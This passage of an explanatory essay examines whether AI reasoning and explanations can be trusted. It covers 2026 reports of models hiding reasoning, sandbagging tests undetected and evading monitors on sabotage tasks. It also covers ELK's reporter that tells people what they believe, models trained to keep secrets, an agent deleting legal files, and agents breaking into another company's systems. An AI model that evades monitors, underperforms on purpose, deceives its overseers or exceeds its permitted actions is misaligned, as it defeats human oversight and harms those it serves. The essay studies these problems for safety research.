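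The result also doesn't carry over easily to the deleted templates. METR's detector could identify missing work because everyone knew the maths problem was hard. Deleting a file takes almost no work, so nothing would look missing if the model wrote that the file was old but deleted it because of its name. Planning to remove the templates secretly over several days would probably take a lot of writing, so METR's argument gives the engineers more reason to expect that they could see such a plan.

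### A text can be unfaithful and still useful

METR's detector measured monitorability rather than faithfulness. A system is monitorable if an observer can tell what it is doing, whether or not its text gives the true reason. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, adds that the observer should be able to tell whether the system is working as intended, from its actions, outputs or any other evidence.

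Suppose the model writes, "I'll remove the legal department's templates because they're old". An engineer who reads this can stop the command, even if the real reason was that the file's name starts with "tmp". The text is unfaithful about the reason but makes the action easy to catch. If the model instead writes, "This name starts with tmp, so I'll delete the file", the text is faithful, but an observer who doesn't know what the file contains might see no cause for alarm. The company needs monitorability to prevent the loss, and it also needs to know the real reason so that it can fix the right rule and prevent the next one.

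*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, found that monitors that could read a model's chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only its actions. The leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and letting the monitor read its reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

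The paper also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing power in total, so a company trying to cut costs has a reason to choose the larger one.

Reasoning text can also help people reconstruct an incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped investigate how OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He believes the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

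### How monitorability fell in 2026

Researchers had expected this source of evidence to be fragile. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and others, including co-authors from several competing AI companies, asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect this evidence. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that technical and commercial pressures could remove this way of seeing into the "black box".

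Two months later, the evidence still looked good. OpenAI wrote that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor, and published a study of whether models could control it. The test gives a model an instruction about its chain of thought, such as not to write "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. A high score is worrying because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep evidence out of it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models followed the instructions less than 10 percent of the time. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", but it used the word several times, noted the mistake and then used it four more times.

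GPT-6 Astra did far better at this in September. Financial Express reports that on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the model followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

At the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning (*Safety overview*, 2026). When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI had seen no evidence of Astra hiding coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's argument.

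Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it usually does. But Infobae quotes OpenAI's finding that, in one evaluation, just telling Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought made it write less. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) argues that a chain of thought can become less revealing in this way even if the model wasn't trained in evasion.

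OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models that may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. These trends are hard to separate, because if the system that raises the flags relies partly on reasoning text, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, sometimes without writing that it has recognised one. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not seeing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises OpenAI's statements about monitorability but argues that they seem to play down how much of it has been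 lost.

The decline continued after GPT-6 Astra. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. AISI then published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which draws on its own pre-release testing of leading models. The paper reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

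### Better prediction, or a different architecture?

On 10 November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers measured how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. They treat both measures as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

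They found that models with lower perplexity after the first stage of training could do more without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is calculated as

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

In the earlier example, a model gave the two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Its average loss was 1.15, so its perplexity was about 3.2, equivalent to a uniform choice among roughly three tokens each time. As models get better at prediction, they can apparently do more of their reasoning in each pass through their layers, so they need to write less of it down.

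Better prediction had earlier made written reasoning useful. In a separate post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, linked the point at which models could use chains of thought productively to GPT-4. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the average loss at that point as about 0.91 on OpenAI's main evaluation set. More recent models have losses below 0.8. Further improvement in prediction may therefore be making written reasoning less necessary.

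Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. In OpenAI's March study, however, one form of reinforcement learning reduced control by more than a factor of ten. The effect evidently depends on how developers train the model. Greater control also may not lead directly to evasion. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control weren't more successful at evading monitors.

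The study also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve reasoning without written steps. The change that has caused most concern is looping. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, describes an architecture that passes an interim result through the network several times before it writes a token. If the company's 60-layer model did this four times, the longest chain of steps it could complete before writing anything would grow from 60 layers to

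60 × 4 = 240

It could then follow the hundred shortcuts without writing down any file names. Looping wouldn't make the weights harder to read, since the same layers run each time. It would only remove the need to put intermediate results into words.

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had developed the model partly with a technique that hides some of its reasoning. Infobae writes that Pachocki called the report confused but didn't deny that Astra used greater depth. OpenAI says that looping, also called recurrent depth, had little or nothing to do with the decline.

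If a particular architecture caused the decline, developers could avoid it, but if general improvement is the cause, better models will tend to be harder to monitor even without loops. The November study gives some support to both explanations, because it found effects from better prediction and from architecture. Showing how much each contributed to Astra's decline would require comparing otherwise similar models with and without loops.

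Outsiders can't make that comparison without information that companies usually keep secret. Redwood Research has proposed that companies report the "opaque serial depth" of their most capable models, which is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can complete without passing through readable text. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, perhaps by interviewing employees, without having to see the architecture. The reports would cover internal prototypes, so a change could become known before a company released a product that used it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also calls for more disclosure.

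Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Such limits would address the cause that OpenAI's own study identified, but they would require rival companies to hold back from improving the quality they compete on most directly.

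Developers might also be able to train models to be more monitorable, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) claims, but choosing what to reward is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum notes that scoring a model's reasoning step by step could make the model safer but its chain of thought harder to monitor. If the company rewarded reasoning that looked careful to an engineer, the model might learn to delete fewer important files, or it might only learn to write more careful-looking reasoning about deleting them.

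## Does using one opaque system to explain another start an infinite regress?

A company that doesn't trust its model to explain itself could build a separate system to do so. But if that system is also a neural network, someone would have to explain it too, and that might require yet another network. This worry predates today's chatbots, and an arcade game provides a clear example.

### The frog that gave reasons

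Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a neural network to take a situation and a move in the game Frogger and give a reason for the move. In Frogger, the player moves a frog across a busy road and then over a river by jumping from log to log. The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a spoken reason. They then wrote a grammar that produced similar sentences, and used these to train the network. In new situations, it gave the right kind of reason 69 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the map, compared with 17 to 20 percent for always giving the most common kind.

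"Right" here meant that the reason matched the grammar. A separate program chose the moves, and the network's training never compared a reason with how that program had chosen. The researchers acknowledged that the reasons need not reflect the real decision process. They then showed 53 people three robots that moved identically. One gave reasons, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers for how good its options were. The robot that gave reasons received the most first-place rankings, and the one that displayed numbers received the most last-place rankings, although its numbers were probably closest to what a game-playing program uses.

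Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a new version of the explainer directly on more than 2,000 moves and reasons from 60 players. Their paper, *Automated Rationale Generation*, describes a frog controlled by tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table estimating how much reward each move will eventually bring in each situation. The program picks the move with the highest estimate. Anyone could look up why such a program moved left, so the explainer was the only black box. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), however, describes the player as a neural network.

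The program could play well using only a seven-by-seven window around the frog. The researchers built one explainer that used the same window and another that used the whole board. When 65 people compared the two, 48 said the whole-board explainer made them more confident in the frog's abilities, and 15 chose the other. So most people preferred reasons that could mention logs and trucks the program didn't need. However, the moves in this study came from human players, so it measured how convincing the reasons were and couldn't show whether they were true of any program.

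Mark Riedl, who worked on both studies, has defended commentary of this kind. He told MIT Technology Review that the commentators on a match against the Go program AlphaGo had described its thinking wrongly, but that he still found their commentary essential for following the game. That is a fair point about watching a game, but the company with the missing templates wants to change how its model behaves, and wrong commentary could lead it to change the wrong thing.

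In 2017, Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, suggested that machine learning in general might end up with one system trained to get an answer and another trained to explain it. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he told an audience in Sydney that people also decide first and come up with an explanation when someone asks. Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don’t*, was amazed by Norvig's comments but found the part about people reasonable. Trevor Darrell, who led a research team in this area, put the idea more bluntly: "The solution to explainable A.I. is more A.I." (quoted in MindBlog, 2017).

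### The argument in four premises

The objection to this solution has four premises:

1. The model is opaque.
2. An explanation of the model has to come from some explainer.
3. An explainer that can do the job is itself opaque.
4. People may trust the output of an opaque system only once someone has explained that system.

Suppose a second model, E₁, reports why the company's model deleted the templates. E₁ is opaque, so the engineers can't trust the report until someone has explained E₁. That explanation has to come from another opaque explainer, E₂, and the engineers can't trust E₂ until they have an explanation from E₃:

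model ← E₁ ← E₂ ← E₃ ← …

If all four premises are true, no explanation of the model is trustworthy. Having E₁ and E₂ explain each other wouldn't help, because the engineers would need to trust each one before trusting the other.

An endless series isn't always a problem. If a disk is full, then it is true that the disk is full, it is true that this is true, and so on forever, but we can find out that the disk is full without reaching the end of the series. The series of explainers is a problem because we can't rely on any explanation until the next one has justified it.

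The argument needs both premise 3 and premise 4. The series stops if it reaches an adequate explainer that people can fully understand. Even if every explainer is opaque, the series doesn't have to start if people can have good grounds for trusting a system that nobody has explained.

When a model explains itself, the company has to worry about a second opaque process within the same system. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that anyone who adds an explanation model has to troubleshoot two models instead of one. A model that explains itself has one set of weights, and anyone who understood them would understand both the deletion and the explanation. But a single fault can affect both. If the model wrongly represented tmpl_contracts as junk, it would probably also describe the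 file as junk. A separate explainer might avoid that mistake, but it could well make it too if developers had trained both models on much the same text.

### Explainers that people can understand

Some explainers are not opaque. An engineer can follow every step of a probe or of a tool that masks part of the input. They can also rename the template file and run the model again without using an explainer network. So premise 3 is false if "the job" means answering a narrow question about the model.

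An infinite regress is more plausible if the explainer must explain any action in words, without being told what to look for. To describe whatever turned out to matter, it would need a wide range of concepts and a good command of language, which at present requires another large network.

Even a simple tool can end the series of explainers only for people who read it correctly. MIT Technology Review describes a study in which Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft and her colleagues gave 11 AI professionals at the company two popular tools that chart what a model has learned. The charts helped some of them spot missing data. But the participants often trusted the charts too much, even after the researchers had altered them to show explanations that made no sense, and some couldn't say what the charts showed. A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion.

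### Doing without the black box

Rudin's solution is to avoid using an opaque model. She argues that if an explanation matched a model completely, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matched in only, say, 90 percent of cases, it would be wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user couldn't tell which cases those were.

This dilemma depends on what an explanation is supposed to do. Rudin is discussing explanations that are themselves models, while the company is asking why the system deleted one file. "It deleted the file because the name began with tmp" could be entirely true of that deletion without being able to replace the system that runs the file server.

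Her alternative works best on tables of meaningful data. Courts in the United States use a system called COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports that a list of three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A short list also leaves less room for typing errors. If people mistype 1 percent of entries, the chance of at least one error in a form with 130 entries is

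1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

An algorithm found the three rules by making this sum as small as possible:

share of cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets how much accuracy the algorithm will give up for a shorter list. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules that gets 35 percent of cases wrong scores 0.38, and a list of ten rules that gets 32 percent wrong scores 0.42. The algorithm chooses the shorter list because its score is lower.

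COMPAS is a weak stand-in for a neural network, though. It is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if they could see it. Her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid is better evidence. The algorithms her team compared on a fixed set of data differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Understanding the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

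Nautilus, a science magazine, describes another case of a readable model exposing an error. A rule-based system trained on hospital records had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Rich Caruana and his colleagues wrote that if the rules contained this mistake, the neural networks had certainly learned it too, where it might have been hard to find. The same article describes an insurance company that chose a readable model over a more accurate neural network. This is consistent with Rudin's position, since she claims only that readable models don't have to be less accurate.

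Rudin has proposed that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the user must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions. Under a rule like this, the company would probably have cleared its disk with a short script and kept its templates. But the company may also want a system that can summarise a contract or answer an employee's question, and nobody knows how to do that with a few simple rules.

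### Language models built to be readable

Researchers have therefore tried to build language models with readable parts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts these attempts into five families, including models divided into specialised modules and models trained to keep most of their connections inactive. The survey includes a model only if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one directly changes the output.

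A concept bottleneck is one way to meet this condition. The network first computes a score for each named concept, then produces its output from those scores alone. The strict version loses any information the named concepts don't cover, so designers often add a side channel to carry it. Gao and colleagues describe this as giving up some fidelity for capability.

The most ambitious example in 2026 was Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Announcing it in February, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) called it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people can understand and to its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that they inserted a layer of concepts between the main network and the step that scores each possible token.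 Because that final step only adds things up, every score splits exactly into parts:

score of a token = sum of the contributions of named concepts + remainder

Suppose the company had used such a model, and the token that begins the delete command scored 2.8. "Temporary file" might have contributed 1.6, "disk space" 0.7 and "legal document" −0.4, with a remainder of 0.9. An engineer could see at once that "temporary file" contributed most. Setting that concept to zero would lower the score by exactly 1.6.

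The remainder matters because it can contain anything. Another company post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, claims that the design forces every prediction through concepts people can interpret. The paper qualifies this, describing a residual alongside the concepts and reporting that larger models rely less on that residual.

The exact sum also covers only the last step. The engineer still wouldn't know why "temporary file" was active for tmpl_contracts, because an ordinary network underneath computed that. The names also have an opaque source. Guide Labs needed labels for over a trillion tokens of text, so it trained another model to assign them from a list of more than 33,000 concepts. A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts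 don't cause its decisions. The sum partly addresses this concern, since each concept's contribution does go into the score. But it doesn't guarantee that the entry named "temporary file" carries only that information.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also found that adding the concept layer carried a small penalty that stayed the same as they increased the computing power a thousandfold. These are the company's own results, on models much smaller than the leading ones. Still, they make it harder to claim that every capable language model must be as opaque as today's.

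### Trusting a source that nobody has explained

Even if every good explainer were opaque, the regress would still depend on premise 4, the weakest part of the argument. People can gain confidence in a claim by understanding where it came from, but they can also check the claim itself. If a program that nobody understands outputs that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying. If an opaque explainer's output is that the letters "tmp" led to the deletion, the engineers can test this by renaming the file and running the model again. Neither check requires knowing how the program or the explainer works.

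Norvig also recommends checking, and in AI Podcast's *Peter Norvig* he says he prefers to talk about trust, validation and verification rather than just explainability. In his example, a lender turns down an applicant and says she didn't have enough collateral. That may be true, or the lender may have objected to her skin colour, and she can't tell which from the explanation. Someone who looks at the lender's decisions across many applicants can detect a bias that no single decision would reveal.

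People also trust one another without inspecting anyone's brain. If premise 4 applied to people, nobody could believe a doctor, a witness or a colleague until someone had explained that person's brain, and the same would be true of the neuroscientists who offered the explanation. The premise would also count against the regress argument, because nobody has fully explained the brains of the people who made it.

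This comparison shows that premise 4 is too strong as a general rule. Language models may still deserve less trust than people, because our reasons for trusting people may not apply to models.

A track record can justify some confidence, as when an accountant's figures have held up for twenty years. But a company may replace its model several times a year, and the old version's record doesn't carry over to the new one. A record also covers only similar cases. If engineers check 300 explanations of ordinary deletions and find no errors, the true error rate for such cases is probably below about 1 percent. That is weak evidence about an unusual deletion, which is when they would most want an explanation. Familiarity isn't a substitute for checking either. In the Future of Life Institute's *Explainable AI a discussion with Dan Weld* (2017), the computer scientist Dan Weld says that interaction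 and shared experience rightly build trust. That is sometimes true, but the professionals in Vaughan's study trusted charts that were nonsense.

People are also built alike, so when a colleague says that she forgot an appointment because she was tired, her listeners know from their own lives how that happens. They have no experience of being a language model, and a human explanation can fit a model badly. Claude said that it carried the one when adding two numbers, but it had computed the sum in a different way.

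Another difference is that people can be punished for false explanations. A witness who lies can go to prison, and an accountant who falsifies figures can lose his licence. A model has no career to protect, and it is unclear whether threats would work on it as they do on people. Courts and customers can punish the company that sells the model, but that gives the company a reason to test the model's explanations only if someone is likely to catch the false ones.

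The most serious difference may be that developers can train an explainer to please. People flatter each other too, but they usually haven't been trained over millions of attempts to say whatever earns the best rating. If the researchers in the Frogger study had used people's ratings as a reward, training would probably have favoured explanations like those of the whole-board explainer, whatever information the program had used.

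### Ryle and the thought before the act

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack the idea that an act is intelligent only if the person first thinks out what to do. Thinking something out is itself an act that people can do intelligently or stupidly. If doing it intelligently required an earlier act of thinking, that act would require another, and so on, and nobody could ever make an intelligent chess move. But people do play chess intelligently, so Ryle concluded that the requirement must be false. A player's intelligence can show in how she plays, without a separate thought before each move.

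The same reasoning applies to the demand for labelled reasons. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had a stored rule behind each question it asked the doctor. But the part that applied the rules didn't look up another rule for how to apply them. If it had, it would have needed yet another rule to apply that one. Any system that acts on labelled reasons must therefore contain a part that works without them, so it makes no sense to demand a label for every step.

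The company can still require labels where they matter. For example, it could require every deletion to pass through a written rule enforced by an ordinary program. MYCIN's unlabelled part was also much easier to understand than a neural network, because people had written the code and could read it. Ryle's regress shows that some part must go unlabelled, but it doesn't make that part easier to understand.

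Ryle's argument also leaves open the possibility that something stored guides an intelligent act. In 2001, the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle that people can use what they know without first thinking about it. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because she knows that this opens the door, but she doesn't stop to consider that fact. If they are right, Ryle refuted only the claim that an intelligent act requires an earlier act of thought. A goal could likewise guide a language model's commands without the model ever stating it.

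In his regress argument, Ryle could rely on the obvious fact that people act intelligently, but a sceptic about AI explanations can simply accept that none of them is trustworthy. The best answer to the sceptic is that people often confirm information from unexplained sources, but that answer works only where they have a way to do so.

### The diamond and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a network called the predictor, which takes in the view from a camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for actions that lead to a predicted video people like. It might find a series of actions that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

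To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. This is its latent knowledge, information it uses but the people watching can't see. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a part of the network that draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but they have to hope that it also answers honestly in cases they can't judge.

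Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
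| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | It is there | "Yes" would be false, so "No" | "Yes" |

In the training cases, as in the top two rows, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss and training does not favor the honest one. Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If people label 10,000 cases and mislabel 20 because of a misleading video, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,980, so training scores the honest reporter lower. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that even training on answers without mistakes does not favor an AI that reports the truth over one that reports what the questioner believes.

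More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a more capable system might find ways around those too. Others have suggested changing the reporter's training reward. The human simulator answers "Yes" whether or not a thief has faked the video, so its answers vary less than an honest reporter's, and one proposal was to reward more varied answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this. It could generate random numbers from the predictor's internal state and use them to pick a situation that fits what a person sees, so its answers would vary a great deal without being any more honest.

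*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns the problem into a theorem. It defines an answer y to a question about Y as honest if the system's own model of the world makes y the most probable value, given what the system observes:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′

An honest answer can be false, since the system may be wrong about the world. The paper proves that if the evaluators make mistakes a system can learn, every system that gets a perfect score from them gives their answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives their answers instead of honest ones.

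The second result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows only that training methods can't guarantee honesty if they don't favor one system over another when both do equally well in training. Such methods may still produce an honest system. The paper also suggests that developers could use interpretability methods to give feedback, which would add evidence from inside the system. However, the proofs assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same concepts. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, treats translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

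The company's explainer could have the same problem. Suppose the engineers train it on deletions whose causes they have worked out themselves. It could learn to read the causes from the model's activations, or it could learn to give whatever reason an engineer would give. Either kind of explainer would pass every test on the training cases. But if the engineers would wrongly conclude that the model deleted a file because of its age, the second kind would give that reason too.

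So a weaker version of premise 4 holds where people can't check a claim. The engineers need some evidence that the explainer's answers depend on what the model represents, and not just on what a person would believe, but they don't need a complete explanation of the explainer.

A simple tool can sometimes provide such evidence. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer when the model's output was wrong. However, the researchers knew the correct answers in advance, which people in the vault case do not. If a network also represents what a person would believe, it may do so along a separate direction, and a probe could pick up that direction instead of the truth.

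## Can a second model be trained to read the first?

A probe tells the company's engineers whether an activation contains one property that they chose in advance. A tool that could answer open questions in words, such as "What did the model take this file for?", would be more useful to them. Researchers have trained two kinds of language model to explain activations in words. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes it without being given a question. Both are themselves large neural networks, which is why the worry about a regress arose. Their usefulness therefore depends largely on whether their explanations are based on the activation.

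### A question with an activation inside it

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) took a copy of the model they wanted to read and trained it to accept that model's activations as part of a prompt. To use the oracle on the deleted templates, an engineer would run the company's model up to the delete command and record the activations at one layer for, say, three tokens. Her prompt to the oracle would contain the layer number, three question marks as placeholders for the activations, and her question.

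While the oracle processes this prompt, a program adds one recorded activation v at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that position in an early layer, and |h| is its length. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), and adding h gives h′ = (3, 9). Without this scaling, a very long v could overwhelm the rest of the prompt and a very short one could have no effect. From this layer on, the oracle can use the placeholder positions through attention, as it does with ordinary words.

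An untrained copy makes little sense of such a prompt, so Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples. Some were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant had to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the largest group, about 600,000 examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or just after the ones whose activations it had received. A program can create and grade examples like these from any text, without human-written answers. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

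None of the examples involved a model with a secret. The researchers then tested the oracles on planted-trait models, which other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these played the game Taboo, each giving hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompts nor the training data. The oracle named it in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that looks inside a model. With models that followed a coded instruction and concealed it, the oracle was right 59 percent of the time and the best earlier tool 52 percent. For one of the three kinds of secret, though, the oracle did worse than the best method that didn't look inside the model.

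An oracle that misses four words out of five is unreliable, but guessing common nouns would almost never produce the right word, so the activations must have contributed something. A second experiment supports this. The researchers trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave them only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" (or another name), and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracles for open models were right about 14 percent of the time and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku 35 percent, while an untrained copy of an open model was right about 5 percent of the time. The open models themselves answered over 80 percent of such questions correctly when asked directly, so their oracles recovered only a small part of the information the models had learned.

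### Reading a state or rebuilding the text

Suppose the engineer asks why the model was about to delete tmpl_contracts, and the oracle's answer is that the file looked like an old leftover. An activation contains a lot of information about the nearby text, and most of the oracle's training was practice in recovering that text. So the oracle may have recovered the fact that the listing showed an old file on a nearly full disk and inferred a reason from that, as any good chatbot could if the engineer pasted in the log. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 critique, calls this problem text inversion.

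An oracle can also answer without using the activation, because it is a capable language model with its own knowledge. When the critics asked oracles about topics that Chinese models censor, the answers came mostly from that knowledge. An oracle's report that a model is hiding facts about a massacre may therefore come from what the oracle learned in its own training, not from the model's activation.

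To rule out text inversion, the critics designed three tasks in which the nearby text doesn't give the answer away:

- The oracle had to predict the answer to a sum before the model had written any of it. It produced the same handful of numbers whatever the sum was.
- The oracle had to tell whether a model had changed its answer to suit the user, from reasoning that never mentioned the user. It couldn't do so reliably.
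- A logic puzzle lacked a key piece of information, and the oracle had to identify what was confusing the model. It couldn't do this either.

The released Qwen3 oracles scored at or near chance on all three. They did better at identifying why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning. But when the critics edited the earlier reasoning to create a different cause, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords.

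The first of these tasks resembles Claude's addition, where reading the activations would have been most valuable because Claude's own explanation was wrong.

Many answers were too vague to be wrong, such as "The model is considering an operation on a file," which would be true of every clean-up the company has run. When the critics pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up, which isn't surprising because Karvonen and colleagues had never trained them to express doubt. The critics did find that oracles could detect a slight artificial change to a model's activations before the change affected the text, and could often choose the right reason from a list. They regard the results as a real setback for the released oracles but think the faults are probably fixable.

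### How far the repairs go

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix them, and first disputed part of the evidence. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. If half the cases in a test call for "Yes", an oracle that always answers "No" scores 50 percent, the same as guessing, even though it may give "Yes" a higher probability in the cases where "Yes" is correct. The original oracle scored 50 percent on a task that tested whether it could tell when a user's view had influenced an answer. But when an influenced case was compared with an uninfluenced one, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability in the influenced case 83 percent of the time, so it did detect something. To use this signal, an engineer would need enough known cases to work out how high the probability of "Yes" must be to count as a "Yes".

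The most effective fix was new training questions. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into a beginning and an end, and write a question about the end. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the beginning but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. An oracle that only rebuilds nearby text should do badly on such questions, so training on them rewards it for extracting more from the activations. The researchers also used text that the target model had written, fed the oracle five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which they added the activations.

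On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone brought it to 0.310. A score for avoiding invention rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the capability gains marginal and write that the oracles still frequently invent things. Oracles trained for one narrow task could match a linear probe but never clearly beat it. In an early run, a model that read the preceding text, with no activations, performed about as well as an oracle. The researchers don't consider this strong evidence, but if it holds up, oracles would add little to ordinary monitoring of text.

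An easier remedy is to ask the same question several times. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. Bauer and colleagues then sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4 percent of the cases, and 94.3 percent of those answers were right. In a thousand cases, an auditor would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them correct, and discard some 283 correct answers along with most of the wrong ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) tested five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence. They also found agreement useful: among twenty samples, it was the best guide for free-text answers. When the auditor can list the possible answers in advance, they found that having the oracle score each one directly works better.

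Checking whether the oracle's answers agree filters out inventions that change from one sample to the next, but not a mistake that the oracle makes every time. If an oracle gives the same few numbers for every sum, its answers may agree closely even when they are wrong.

### From activation to text and back

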